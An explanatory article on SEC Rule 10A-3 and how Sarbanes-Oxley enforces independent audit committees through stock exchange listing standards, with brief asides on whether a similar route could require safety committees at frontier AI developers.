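# SEC Rule 10A-3: Enforcing Audit Committee Mandates Through Stock Exchange Listing Standards, and Who Could Enforce Similar Mandates on AI Developers

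## Exchanges, listings and audit committees

SEC Rule 10A-3 is a US securities regulation that makes an independent audit committee a condition of having shares listed on an American stock exchange. An audit committee is a group of directors on a company's board who oversee its financial reporting and its outside auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, adopted the rule in April 2003 on instructions from Congress and explained it in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). Congress had the SEC order the exchanges to refuse or remove any company without such a committee, instead of ordering companies to form one. Companies therefore comply in order to get or keep a listing, whereas under an ordinary statute they would comply to avoid a fine or a lawsuit.

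### What a listing is worth

An issuer is a company that sells securities, such as shares or bonds, to the public. When an exchange admits those securities to trading, which is called listing, the company becomes a listed issuer.

The most visible benefit of listing is the money a company can raise. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, usually on the day an exchange begins trading them. According to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026), by 20 November 2026 the year's IPOs had raised about $201.8 billion on Nasdaq and $20.8 billion on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the two main American exchanges. The listing remains useful after the offering because shareholders can sell within seconds at a public price, and investors pay more for an asset they can easily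 sell. Founders and employees can turn their holdings into cash, and the company can buy other firms with its own shares instead of borrowing. Listing also opens the company to the many investment funds, including those that track a stock index, that hold few or no unlisted shares.

Still, no company has to list. It can raise money privately, and even shares that the public already owns can trade without an exchange. The SEC's *Listing Standards* (2024) points companies to over-the-counter markets, where dealers trade with one another and which may have their own requirements. Companies dislike ending up there because trading is usually thinner and the price less favourable, but they also respond to the burdens of being public. In a December 2025 speech summarised in IR Impact's *IPOs, crypto and deregulation* (2025), SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that accumulated rules had helped to cut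 the number of listed US firms by roughly 40 percent since the mid-1990s. Mergers and the growth of private capital are rival explanations. Whatever the cause, a rule enforced through listings now reaches fewer companies than it would have thirty years ago.

### Exchanges as regulators

An exchange is an organised market in which brokers trade securities under common rules. The NYSE goes back to a 1792 agreement among New York brokers, and for more than a century it operated under private rules. These covered its member brokers and, increasingly, the companies whose shares they traded. From 1899 the NYSE had companies sign a listing agreement committing them to regular financial reports.

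When Congress began to regulate the markets after the crash of 1929, it built on this arrangement. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the existing exchanges to register with the SEC and to function as what are now called self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that US law requires to write and enforce rules under SEC supervision. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), Congress chose this model because it thought that policing the inner workings of the securities business from Washington would cost too much. It also wanted people who understood trading practices to be close to the rulemaking, and it saw that exchanges could hold their members to ethical standards stricter than the law's. In 1938, when Congress extended the model to brokers who dealt outside the exchanges, it warned that government regulation alone would mean "minute, detailed,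 and rigid regulation of business conduct by law".

Self-regulation is compulsory for exchanges. Under section 6 of the 1934 Act, the SEC may not register an exchange unless it has the capacity to enforce the securities laws and its own rules on its members. In a 2003 notice about Nasdaq, the SEC described exchanges as exercising "delegated governmental power". Exchanges are also businesses, and the SEC conceded in its 2004 release that a conflict of interest is inherent in any body that regulates the firms it serves, and that listed companies are one source of that conflict. Congress knew of the problem and accepted it as a drawback of the system.

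The "members" in the statute are brokerage firms, not the companies whose shares they trade. An exchange's power over a company comes from the conditions the company accepts in order to list, called listing standards. *Listing Standards*, an entry on the SEC's website for investors, divides them into initial standards, which a company must meet before trading starts, and continued standards, which it must keep meeting afterwards. If a company fails to meet the continued standards, the exchange may delist it, that is, remove its securities from the exchange.

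Many listing standards are numerical. For example, under a rule that took effect in January 2026, Nasdaq speeds up delisting for shares whose closing bid price is $0.10 or less for ten consecutive business days (Dunshee, 2026). Others, including the audit committee requirement, concern how a company governs itself. Numerical standards are easy to check, but deciding whether a director is truly independent of management takes judgment, and in practice the exchange relies a good deal on what the company tells it.

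Donald, Elzweig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Crisis at the Audit Committee* that listing requirements taken alone are only contract terms between a company and its exchange, so the exchanges' early audit committee rules created no general legal duty to have a committee. State corporation law, which governs most of what American boards do, created no such duty either, since it lets a board set up committees but does not require an audit committee.

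### Audit committees and outside auditors

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, then examines the records behind those statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances. Investors rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. But the company pays the auditor, and if managers also choose the auditor and settle the terms of its work, they are in effect hiring the firm that checks their work.

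The standard illustration is McKesson & Robbins, which reported more than $87 million of assets in 1937, about $19 million of which did not exist. Its president, a convicted fraudster living under a false name, had invented customers, suppliers and inventory. As Donald and colleagues recount, he had appointed the auditor, Price Waterhouse, himself. The directors, with rare exceptions, had no part in arranging the audit and never saw the detailed report, which went to the president. The SEC's investigators found that the audit had missed the fraud even though it followed the accepted practice of the day. In 1940 the SEC recommended that a committee of directors who were not officers of the company, rather than management, nominate the auditor and arrange the details of the engagement.

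An audit committee's core job is still to stand between the auditor and management, so that the auditor can take a disagreement about the accounts to someone other than the executive who caused it. The committee also reviews the company's internal controls, which are procedures meant to prevent theft and keep errors out of the accounts. The SEC said in its 2003 release that members should be independent of management because managers face pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and pay tied to the share price can make that pressure worse. Directors who draw no salary from the company have less reason to go along with flattering figures.

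Some early evidence for independent audit committees came from the SEC's bribery cases of the 1970s. In a letter to the head of the NYSE, SEC chairman Roderick Hills reported that companies that had made questionable payments almost always used misleading records to hide them from outside auditors and directors (Hills 1976). Some of the companies in the SEC's then-recent cases had no audit committee. In all but one of the rest, the committee had existed for only part of the period or was not wholly independent of management. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hills looked only at companies that had been caught and had no figures for comparable companies with clean records.

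Pressure on companies to form audit committees grew gradually before 2002. The SEC recommended the committees from 1940 without requiring them, and in surveys the share of responding corporations that had one rose from 32 percent in 1970 to 87 percent in 1976. In March 1977 the SEC approved an NYSE rule that made an audit committee of independent directors a condition of listing, and the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq followed in the late 1980s. In 1998 the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' association that then ran Nasdaq, sponsored a Blue Ribbon Committee on audit committees, and in December 1999 the exchanges adopted most of its recommendations.

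The NYSE's 1999 proposal, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999) sets out in full, is a good example of a governance listing standard. Each company was to have at least three audit committee members with no relationship to it that might interfere with their independence. All of them had to be able to read financial statements or learn to do so within a reasonable time, and one needed accounting or financial management expertise. The company's own board would judge whether members had these qualifications, and about once a year the company would confirm to the NYSE in writing that they did. The NYSE had to file the text with the SEC, which published it for comment and had to approve it before it took effect. Most companies that wrote to the NYSE agreed with the proposal, but some doubted that such rules would do much to prevent fraud or failures of financial reporting.

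Two bankruptcies soon supported that doubt. Enron, an energy trading company, had kept debts and bad investments off its balance sheet by moving them into partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, had turned losses into reported profits by recording billions of dollars of operating costs as long-term investments. It filed in July 2002. Both companies had exchange listings, audit committees and the same outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002.

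### The chain of enforcement

Sarbanes-Oxley made the exchanges' audit committee standards federal policy but still relies on the exchanges to impose them. It required the SEC to adopt a rule directing the exchanges to prohibit the listing of any company whose audit committee falls short of minimum standards. These standards cover matters such as the members' independence and the committee's power over the auditor. The exchanges write them into their listing conditions and may add stricter ones, but they may not weaken the federal minimum.

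The idea of working through the exchanges predates the Act. In his 1976 letter, Hills asked the NYSE to revise its listing policies because that would achieve the SEC's aims "without increasing direct government regulation". He also wrote that an NYSE listing might become less attractive if the exchange imposed burdens that companies could avoid elsewhere. The NYSE went ahead, and for about a decade a company that objected to the requirement could seek a listing on the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq instead. The 2002 Act bound every exchange at once, so that none could attract companies by requiring less than the federal minimum.

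Companies can still avoid Rule 10A-3's requirements by leaving their exchange or never listing, because the requirements apply only to listed issuers. The SEC stated in 2003 that none of them apply to companies that file public financial reports but have no listing. This gap matters little for a large company with many shareholders, since leaving the exchange is a drastic step, but it matters more for a company that has not yet listed and can wait.

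An exchange in this position is a gatekeeper, a third party whose cooperation a firm needs and who can withhold it if the firm breaks a rule. Writers on securities law more often apply the word to auditors, who also fit the definition because a listed company needs an audit opinion and the auditor can refuse to give a clean one. Gatekeepers appeal to lawmakers because the government has to supervise only a handful of exchanges instead of several thousand companies, and because the exchange already deals with each company and controls the listing it wants to keep.

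This arrangement interests people who write AI law because they face a similar problem. One proposal would require each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to have a safety committee, a board committee of independent directors with authority over whether and how the company deploys such a model. Like an audit committee, it would address the worry that managers under market pressure are judging their own work. A statute could create the duty in a sentence, but someone would have to check that the committees exist and are independent, and be able to penalize a developer that ignores the requirement.

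Exchanges could enforce a safety committee mandate on some developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a possible listing in June 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). But not every frontier developer is listed, and an exchange has nothing to withhold from a company that never applies to it. A mandate that also covered those developers would need another gatekeeper that controls something they cannot do without.

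## How the mandate passes from Congress to the company

### What Congress ordered

The audit committee mandate comes from section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added subsection 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The subsection's main sentence imposes a duty only on the SEC. The agency had 270 days from 30 July 2002 to adopt a rule barring the listing of any company that fails a requirement in paragraphs (2) to (6). Those paragraphs cover the committee's authority over the auditor, the independence of committee members, complaints about accounting, outside advisers and funding. The rule must also give companies a chance to correct a defect before they lose their listing.

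Congress worded the five paragraphs as commands, such as "each issuer shall provide for appropriate funding" of its auditor and the committee's advisers. The only consequence subsection (m) sets out for violating them is the listing ban, and the SEC treated them as applying only to listed companies. Read alone, the paragraphs appear to bind companies directly, including many unlisted ones, because section 10A defines an issuer to include companies that file public reports without having a listing.

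Congress could have imposed the duty directly, as it did in other parts of section 10A. Those parts make it unlawful for an auditor to sell bookkeeping and various other services to a company it audits. They also require a company to tell the SEC within one business day if its auditor reports to the board that management has left a serious illegal act uncorrected. If the company does not, the auditor must resign or send the SEC its report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully does neither. Congress set no comparable penalty for violating the audit committee requirements. It preserved the SEC's general powers, however, so the SEC can still bring an ordinary enforcement action against a company that lies in its annual report about who sits on the committee.

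The mandate binds each party differently. The SEC has a statutory duty to make the rule, and a court can order it to act if it is late. The exchanges must follow SEC rules and enforce their own, or face SEC sanctions. The company only has to meet a condition for being listed on an exchange.

### From proposal to compliance

The SEC published its proposal in January 2003 and took comments until 18 February, receiving more than 185. Minton (2003) reported in *Summary of Comments*, the SEC staff's digest of the letters, that the treatment of foreign companies drew the most responses. Some countries do not let a board hand the choice of auditor to a committee, and others, such as Germany, give employees seats on the board. The SEC addressed these conflicts with specific exemptions and clarifications. The commissioners adopted the final rule on 1 April (SEC press release, 2003), and it took effect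 on 25 April, one day before the statutory deadline.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley becomes law and the 270 days begin |
| January 2003 | SEC proposes the rule |
| 1 April 2003 | SEC votes to adopt the rule, effective 25 April |
| 15 July 2003 | Exchanges' draft standards due at the SEC |
| 4 November 2003 | SEC approves the NYSE and Nasdaq standards |
| 1 December 2003 | Deadline for every exchange to have approved standards |
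| First annual meeting after 15 January 2004, and no later than 31 October 2004 | Most listed companies must comply |
| 31 July 2005 | Foreign companies and small businesses must comply |

The SEC first proposed that the exchanges' standards take effect within a year of the rule's publication, a deadline that would have fallen during the 2004 season of annual meetings. Shareholders elect directors at those meetings, and companies did not want to call special ones just to fill an audit committee. In the final rule, the SEC therefore tied compliance to each company's annual meeting. It gave more time to foreign companies, some of which had few qualified candidates at home, and to small businesses, which it defined as US or Canadian companies with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million in publicly held shares. Nasdaq had previously excused such companies from having a fully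 independent committee.

After the SEC adopted Rule 10A-3, the exchanges wrote their own rules to apply it to listed companies. Under amendments Congress made in 1975, the SEC must approve an exchange's rule change if it finds the change consistent with the Exchange Act, and must otherwise reject it. This review let the SEC check that each exchange had written Rule 10A-3's minimum audit committee standards into its own rulebook.

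The two largest markets were well ahead of the timetable. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*, the SEC published Nasdaq's draft for comment on 17 March 2003, two weeks before adopting its own rule, and the NYSE's on 11 April. Both markets had begun revising their governance standards in 2002, at the SEC's request, after the corporate failures of that period. The standards the SEC approved in November also went well beyond the federal minimum. FindLaw's *SEC Approves NYSE and NASDAQ Proposals Relating to Director Independence* explains that both markets required most of a company's directors to be independent, and that the NYSE also required independent committees for board nominations and executive pay. Both exempted controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half the voting power, from these additions but not from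 the audit committee requirement.

### Why the SEC needed a statute

The SEC had tried to impose a governance rule through listing standards before, and had lost in court. In 1984 General Motors announced a second class of common stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE had long required one vote per share, but it was unwilling to enforce this standard and two years later asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC responded in July 1988 with Rule 19c-4, which barred every exchange from listing a company that took away or reduced existing shareholders' voting rights, even if the shareholders had voted for the change. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck it down in June 1990.

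Rule 19c-4 worked like Rule 10A-3, but Congress had not asked for it. The SEC relied on section 19(c) of the Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it amend exchange rules "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. Judge Williams (1990), in *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent*, objected that one can describe a law's purpose as broadly as one likes, so the purpose has to be read together with the means Congress chose. The SEC's strongest argument rested on section 14, which mainly governs what companies must disclose when they ask shareholders for proxies, the authorisations by which shareholders vote without attending a meeting. In the court's view, that section did not extend to how many votes a share carries. Williams also cited the Senate committee that had worked on the Act, which denied any intention of giving the SEC power to interfere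 in corporate management.

The court also worried that if a general interest in fair voting could justify Rule 19c-4, it could justify SEC control over everything else in the exchanges' governance standards. Williams included independent audit committees among these subjects, which he described as "traditionally governed by state law". The SEC could then create a federal corporate law and enforce it by controlling access to the capital markets. The SEC also argued that a common minimum standard would stop exchanges from competing for listings by weakening shareholders' rights. Williams thought this argument could equally justify bringing all of state corporate law under SEC control, and he found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress had intended that.

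After the decision, the SEC could still encourage exchanges to propose their own governance standards and then approve them. While the case was pending, it approved an NYSE filing that adopted the exact text of Rule 19c-4 as the exchange's own policy. Williams quoted a law professor who called the practice of hinting until an exchange proposes what the SEC wants "regulation by raised eyebrow". The NYSE adopted its 1977 audit committee standard in much this way, after Hills's letter. The method's weakness is that each exchange must consent. Section 301 removed that requirement. It also settled the question of the SEC's authority, because the court had ruled only on what the existing Act allowed, and Congress was free to change the Act.

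### Two later uses of the design

Congress used the same design again in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. In Section 952, it directed the SEC to make exchanges refuse to list companies whose compensation committee, the group of directors that sets executives' pay, is not independent. The SEC did this through Rule 10C-1. Congress had written the basic tests of independence for audit committees itself, but it let each exchange define independence for compensation committees, as long as the exchange considers the fees a director receives from the company and the director's affiliations with it. Controlled companies are exempt from the compensation committee requirement.

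Section 954 concerns executive pay that was based on incorrect financial figures. Under Rule 10D-1, a listed company must adopt and follow a policy for recovering such pay when it corrects its accounts. The policy must cover the three financial years before the correction became necessary. A company that has a policy but doesn't recover the pay can be delisted, so the rule covers conduct as well as the structure of the board.

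These provisions took much longer to reach companies than section 301 did. Congress gave the SEC 360 days to adopt the compensation committee rule, and the SEC adopted it in June 2012, about eleven months late. Congress set no deadline for the pay recovery rule required by section 954. The SEC proposed that rule in 2015 and adopted it in October 2022, more than twelve years after the statute. Throughout that time, listed companies had no duty under section 954, because a mandate of this kind binds companies only after both the SEC and the exchanges have acted. Congress could have avoided the delay by placing the duty on companies directly, with a start date in the statute.

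### What an exchange may add on its own

The SEC cannot order a new governance standard without a statute, but an exchange might propose one voluntarily. How far an exchange can go is now disputed. In 2020 Nasdaq proposed that its listed companies publish statistics on the gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity of their directors. They would also need at least two directors from groups Nasdaq defined as diverse, or have to explain why they did not have them. The SEC approved the rules, and two advocacy groups challenged the approval. In December 2024 the full Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the approval by nine votes to eight.

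The court decided the case on a clause that Congress added to the Exchange Act in 1975, which bars exchanges from using their authority under the Act to regulate "matters not related to the purposes" of the Act. Judge Oldham (2024), in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, concluded from the Act's text and history that its main purposes are to prevent fraud, manipulation and excessive speculation and to promote competition between markets. A listing standard needs some connection to these purposes. The SEC had argued that large investors wanted the information, but the majority held that investor demand was not enough.

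The audit committee requirement easily passes this test. The majority accepted that independent directors can guard against financial wrongdoing, and noted that Congress had required independent audit committees after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It also used section 10A(m) to defend Nasdaq's separate requirement that most directors be independent, reasoning that if Congress believes independent committee members help to prevent fraud, an exchange can reasonably believe the same about independent directors on the full board.

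An exchange rule requiring safety committees at AI developers would be harder to defend. Oldham said an exchange could not adopt a rule to protect investors or the public from the dangers of tobacco. The same objection would apply if an exchange, on its own initiative, required safety committees in order to protect the public from dangerous models. The exchange might argue that the committees keep developers from misleading investors about their safety practices. That argument could support a disclosure requirement, but it is a weak basis for giving directors the power to stop a deployment. The objection would not apply if Congress ordered the standard itself, as it did for audit committees in section 301.

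Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, stressed that Nasdaq is a private company. Companies list there by contract and can move to a competing exchange if they dislike its rules. In his view, Congress had given the SEC only a limited role in reviewing those rules, and the majority had turned that role into a duty to override business decisions.

Williams had read the same clause in a way that favours the dissenters. He argued in 1990 that an exchange exercises government authority when it disciplines its member brokers, but not when it delists a company, so listing standards that do not regulate members need not relate to the Act's purposes. That is the better account of how listing works, since the exchange's power over a company comes from their agreement. But an exchange cannot count on a court adopting it. Nasdaq said it would not seek further review of the Fifth Circuit's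 decision, according to Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024). Opponents of a new standard can petition either the D.C. Circuit or their home circuit under the Exchange Act, and either court can vacate the SEC's approval nationwide.

### Arguments for and against using the exchanges

The practical argument for this route is that the exchanges already had much of what it required, including tests of independence and delisting procedures with notice, a hearing and an appeal. The SEC could therefore limit its own rule to the statute's two tests, which concern fees from the company and affiliation with it, and leave other relationships to the exchanges. By its own count, the SEC had nine registered exchanges and the brokers' association behind Nasdaq to supervise, compared with about 7,250 listed companies.

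Speed is a less certain advantage of this route. It took fifteen months from the signing of Sarbanes-Oxley to approved standards at the NYSE and Nasdaq, which is quick for two successive rounds of rulemaking. But the SEC had a statutory deadline and the exchanges had started early. The pay recovery rule, which had neither a deadline nor an early start, shows that the route does not guarantee speed.

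Supporters also valued the exchanges' adaptability and knowledge of their markets. By Minton's count, thirteen commenters wanted the SEC to leave any further tests of independence to the exchanges, while ten wanted stricter criteria than the statute's. For similar reasons, the SEC let each exchange decide how much time to give a company to correct a breach.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, replied that differing definitions would confuse investors and encourage a race to the bottom. The standards approved in 2003 did differ. On the NYSE, a director who worked for one of the company's suppliers or customers did not count as independent if yearly business between the two firms exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2 percent of the supplier's or customer's revenue. Nasdaq's limit for similar dealings was the greater of $200,000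 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue. The lower dollar figure makes sense for a market with many small companies. It is less obvious why the percentage limit for a large supplier should depend on where its customer is listed.

The federal minimum limits how far such a race can go, but it does not cover ordinary commercial ties. Rule 10A-3 by itself would let an executive of the company's main lender sit on the audit committee. In areas the rule does not cover, investors depend on the exchange's own standards and on the SEC's willingness to reject weak ones.

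A more basic objection is that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible. Suppose a company keeps a director on its audit committee who is plainly not independent. Congress has told the SEC to act, the SEC has told the exchange to act, and the exchange may have relied on the company's own board for its information. The SEC has no specific penalty for the company's breach, so it must press the exchange, which earns fees from the company. If the law placed the duty directly on companies, a single agency would be accountable for their compliance.

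Another weakness is that the mandate does not reach unlisted companies, including those whose shares trade over the counter. The systems that publish dealers' prices for these shares have no agreement with the companies and set no standards for them. Within the listed market, the mandate is broad. Section 301 covers "any security", and the SEC refused requests to exempt bonds as a class. A privately owned company that lists its bonds on an exchange therefore needs a compliant audit committee, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for certain subsidiaries of listed companies.

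## What the committee must look like and do

Rule 10A-3 sets the federal minimum that the exchanges' own rules must meet. Paragraph (b) of the current text, eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, contains five standards, on independence, the outside auditor, complaints, advisers and funding. The SEC has amended the rule only twice since 2003, most recently in January 2008.

### Powers over the auditor, complaints and money

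The committee must be "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the outside auditor, and the auditor must report directly to it. The committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The SEC said in 2003 that this responsibility includes the power to dismiss the auditor and the final say on all audit fees and terms.

The committee doesn't have to do all of this work itself. Some commenters asked the SEC to spell out which oversight tasks stay with management, but the SEC let each committee decide how closely to be involved. Shareholders also keep any power they have to elect or ratify the auditor, but if the company recommends a firm to them, the committee must make the recommendation. Where foreign law forbids a board to delegate the choice of auditor, the committee must have whatever role the law allows, such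 as advising the full board.

The complaints standard exists because an audit committee gets much of its information from the managers it oversees. The committee must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing, whoever sends them. It must also give employees a way to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Consultants, companies that sell complaint-handling services and several investor representatives wanted more detailed requirements. The SEC declined to add them, saying that a company with a handful of employees and a multinational with thousands could need very different systems.

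The committee may hire independent lawyers and other advisers whenever it decides it needs them. This matters most in an investigation, when the company's usual lawyers may be taking instructions from the executives under suspicion. The company must fund the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, and the committee decides how much is appropriate. Congress had required funding only for the auditor and the advisers. The SEC added administrative expenses after commenters pointed out that management could otherwise leave the committee without money. The SEC set no upper limit, since most commenters thought a cap would defeat the purpose of the requirement. They expected the rest of the board, and the members' legal duties to the company, to keep the committee from overspending.

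### How the rule defines independence

A committee member must pass two tests. Under the fee test, the member may not accept "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. A salary counts as such a fee, so the test excludes every executive and employee. A fixed pension for past work does not count unless it depends on continued service.

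The ban on fees other than board pay has no exception for small amounts. Several exchanges already allowed small payments, and companies and their advisers asked the SEC to do the same. The SEC refused because Congress had written "any" in this provision but had made an exception for small amounts elsewhere in the Act. The rule sets no maximum for board pay, so a director who receives most of her income from board fees passes the test, even though she would lose that income if she lost her seat.

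The fee test also covers indirect payments. A fee counts if it goes to the member's spouse, minor child or stepchild, or to an older child or stepchild who lives with the member. It also counts if it goes to a firm in which the member is a partner, an executive officer or holds a similar position, such as managing director. For firms, the rule covers only accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking and financial advisory services.

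Under the affiliation test, a committee member may not be an "affiliated person" of the company or a subsidiary. An affiliate is a person or firm that controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or any other means. An affiliated firm's executive officers, general partners, managing members and directors who are also its employees count as affiliates too, so an executive of the company's parent cannot serve.

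Control depends on the facts of each case, so the SEC added a safe harbour for people who are not executive officers and own no more than 10 percent of any class of a company's voting shares. The rule treats them as not controlling the company, without further inquiry. Owning more does not make someone an affiliate, or even create a presumption that they are one. The SEC added a paragraph to the rule to make this clear, because some commenters had feared that people would read 10 percent as a ceiling.

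Both tests apply only to current relationships. The SEC let the exchanges decide how long a former employee or adviser must wait before joining the committee. Investment companies such as mutual funds have the same fee test but a different affiliation test, which covers ties to the firms that manage the fund and sell its shares.

### Three directors

Suppose a listed manufacturer is considering three of its directors for the audit committee. Alvarez is a partner in a large law firm, Brandt holds 12 percent of the votes, and Chen is an executive officer of the bank that lends the company most of its money.

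Alvarez fails the fee test because her firm bills the manufacturer $40,000 a year for work on its leases, even though colleagues in another city do all of it. The SEC wanted to cover anyone whose income the fees could directly affect, including partners who do none of the work. Alvarez can stay on the board, but to join the committee she must leave the partnership or the company must find other lawyers. The SEC thought this reasonable because replacing a firm whose fees are trivial should not be much of a burden.

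The result would be different if Alvarez were a salaried lawyer at the firm instead of a partner. The SEC thought that excluding every employee of an adviser would be too broad, so a junior lawyer who spent all her time on the manufacturer's leases could pass the federal test. The distinction makes some sense if the concern is profit from the fees, but less if it is loyalty to an important client.

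Brandt receives nothing from the company except board pay, so she passes the fee test. She is outside the safe harbour because she has 12 percent of all the votes, which means she must own more than 10 percent of at least one class of voting shares. The company therefore has to work out whether she controls it. If another shareholder holds 55 percent of the votes, she almost certainly doesn't control the company and can serve on the committee. She probably does control it, and so can't serve, if the other shares are widely scattered and a shareholder agreement lets her choose the chief executive.

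Brandt's stake gives her influence even without control, but it also gives her a reason to want honest accounts, since she has more to lose from a fraud than most shareholders. The NYSE takes a similar view. Its standards focus on independence from management, and even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director. The problem is different with a controlling shareholder, who can direct management and may gain from deals with the company at the other shareholders' expense.

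Chen passes both tests. The SEC stated that the fee test does not cover lending, holding accounts, clearing cheques, stock brokerage, custody or cash management. Neither Chen nor the bank owns any of the company's shares, so the safe harbour appears to protect both, even if the loan agreement lets the bank veto large acquisitions. He would fail the fee test if the bank also earned a fee for advising on a merger.

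Chen's result is the most worrying of the three. His bank may have far more at stake in the manufacturer's accounts than Alvarez's firm does, and it may want bad news hidden until the company has repaid the loan. If Congress copied these tests for safety committees at AI developers, an executive of the developer's main cloud computing supplier could pass them, as long as the supplier did not control the developer or sell it one of the five listed services.

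### Companies without a committee, and committees of one

A company cannot avoid the standards by having no audit committee. Sarbanes-Oxley defines the entire board as the audit committee if the company has not formed one. Every director must then pass both independence tests. Most American boards include the chief executive, who fails the fee test, so most companies would breach the standards by not forming a committee. A company whose directors are all independent can lawfully have the whole board act as the committee, but it must disclose this in its annual report.

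The rule sets no minimum size, so a single independent director would satisfy it. It also does not require a written charter, a set number of meetings or any knowledge of accounting. Congress addressed expertise by requiring companies to tell investors whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it does not, to explain why.

### Who is exempt

The SEC exempted certain categories of companies and relationships, but declined to grant waivers to individual companies. Some exchanges already let a company appoint a non-independent member in "exceptional and limited circumstances", and the exchanges mostly wanted to keep this exception. Some commenters worried that companies had used or would use such exceptions more widely than intended, and the SEC left the exception out of the federal rule. It also refused to exempt small companies, noting that they too had committed financial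 fraud.

The most substantial exemption is for foreign companies with a board of auditors. In Japan and Italy, for example, company law provides for auditors or a board of auditors that is separate from the board of directors and supervises the company on the shareholders' behalf. An audit committee would duplicate much of that work and might come into conflict with the other body. A foreign company is therefore exempt if it meets these conditions:

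- The law or listing rules of its home country require or allow such a body, require it to be at least partly separate from the board of directors, and set standards for its independence.
- Management does not elect the body, and no executive officer sits on it.
- The body is responsible for the outside auditor, as far as local law permits.

The standards on complaints, advisers and funding still apply to the board of auditors where local law allows. The main concession is that its members need not meet the American definition of independence.

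Foreign companies that do have an audit committee get narrower exemptions. Employees who are not executives may sit on the committee if local law, the company's governing documents or a labour agreement gives them a seat, because they can also act as a check on management. A representative of a foreign government that owns part of the company may be a full member, but a representative of any other controlling shareholder may attend only as an observer without a vote. Some commenters asked the SEC to let American companies have such observers too, but it declined.

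The rule also lets a subsidiary list bonds without its own committee if its parent has listed common shares and is subject to the rule. The parent must own at least half of the subsidiary or include it in its consolidated accounts, so that the parent's committee can oversee the subsidiary's reporting. If the subsidiary lists its own common shares, it needs its own committee to protect its public shareholders. A related exemption lets a director serve on the boards of two affiliated companies and still count as independent, if the director is otherwise independent of both.

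Passive trusts are exempt because they have no board from which to form a committee. A royalty trust, for example, may only collect income from oil wells and pass it to its investors. Securities backed by pools of loans are exempt for a similar reason, and so are foreign governments that list bonds. The SEC refused to exempt exchange-traded funds that have boards of directors.

A company that relies on the board-of-auditors exemption, or on most of the exemptions from the independence tests, must disclose this to investors and assess whether its reliance would materially harm the committee's ability to act independently. The same duty applies to newly listed companies, which can reach full independence in stages. Investor groups supported the requirement, but a company has little incentive to conclude that its own arrangements are harmful, so the disclosure is more useful for identifying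 which companies use an exemption than for judging the effect.

### What the NYSE and Nasdaq add

The exchanges' own rules cover many of the matters that the federal minimum leaves open. Section 303A.06 of the NYSE (2026) Listed Company Manual incorporates Rule 10A-3 by reference, and section 303A.07 adds further requirements. Nasdaq's equivalent is Rule 5605(c).

| Subject | Federal floor | NYSE | Nasdaq |
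|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No minimum | At least three members | At least three members |
| Financial knowledge | None required | All members financially literate, or literate within a reasonable time; one with accounting or financial management expertise | All members able to read financial statements when appointed; one with a background that gives financial sophistication |
| Further independence tests | None | No material relationship with the company; specific bars on various ties, most reaching back three years | Nasdaq's own definition of independence, also with three-year bars; no part in preparing the company's accounts in the past three years |
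| Written charter | Not required | Required, with a yearly evaluation of the committee | Required, with a yearly review of the charter |
| Internal audit function | Not required | Required within a year of listing | Not required |
| Exception for unusual circumstances | None | None | One member may fall short of Nasdaq's own definition for up to two years, but must still pass the federal tests |

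The federal and exchange tests exclude different people. Suppose a finance chief retired last year on a fixed pension. The federal tests would let him join the audit committee now, since he is no longer an employee and the pension doesn't count as a fee. The NYSE would make him wait until three years after he left. Now suppose a professor earns $10,000 a year advising the company. That is below the NYSE's limit on direct pay of $120,000 in any twelve-month period, so she can probably count as an independent director on the full board, but the federal fee test keeps her off the audit committee. The NYSE's tests also cover more relatives, including parents, siblings and in-laws.

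On top of these specific bars, the company's board must determine that each director has no material relationship with the company. The NYSE acknowledges in its commentary that it cannot foresee every conflict, and mentions banking, charitable and family ties among those a board should consider. Chen's position at the bank would therefore at least come up for discussion, but his fellow directors would decide whether it matters.

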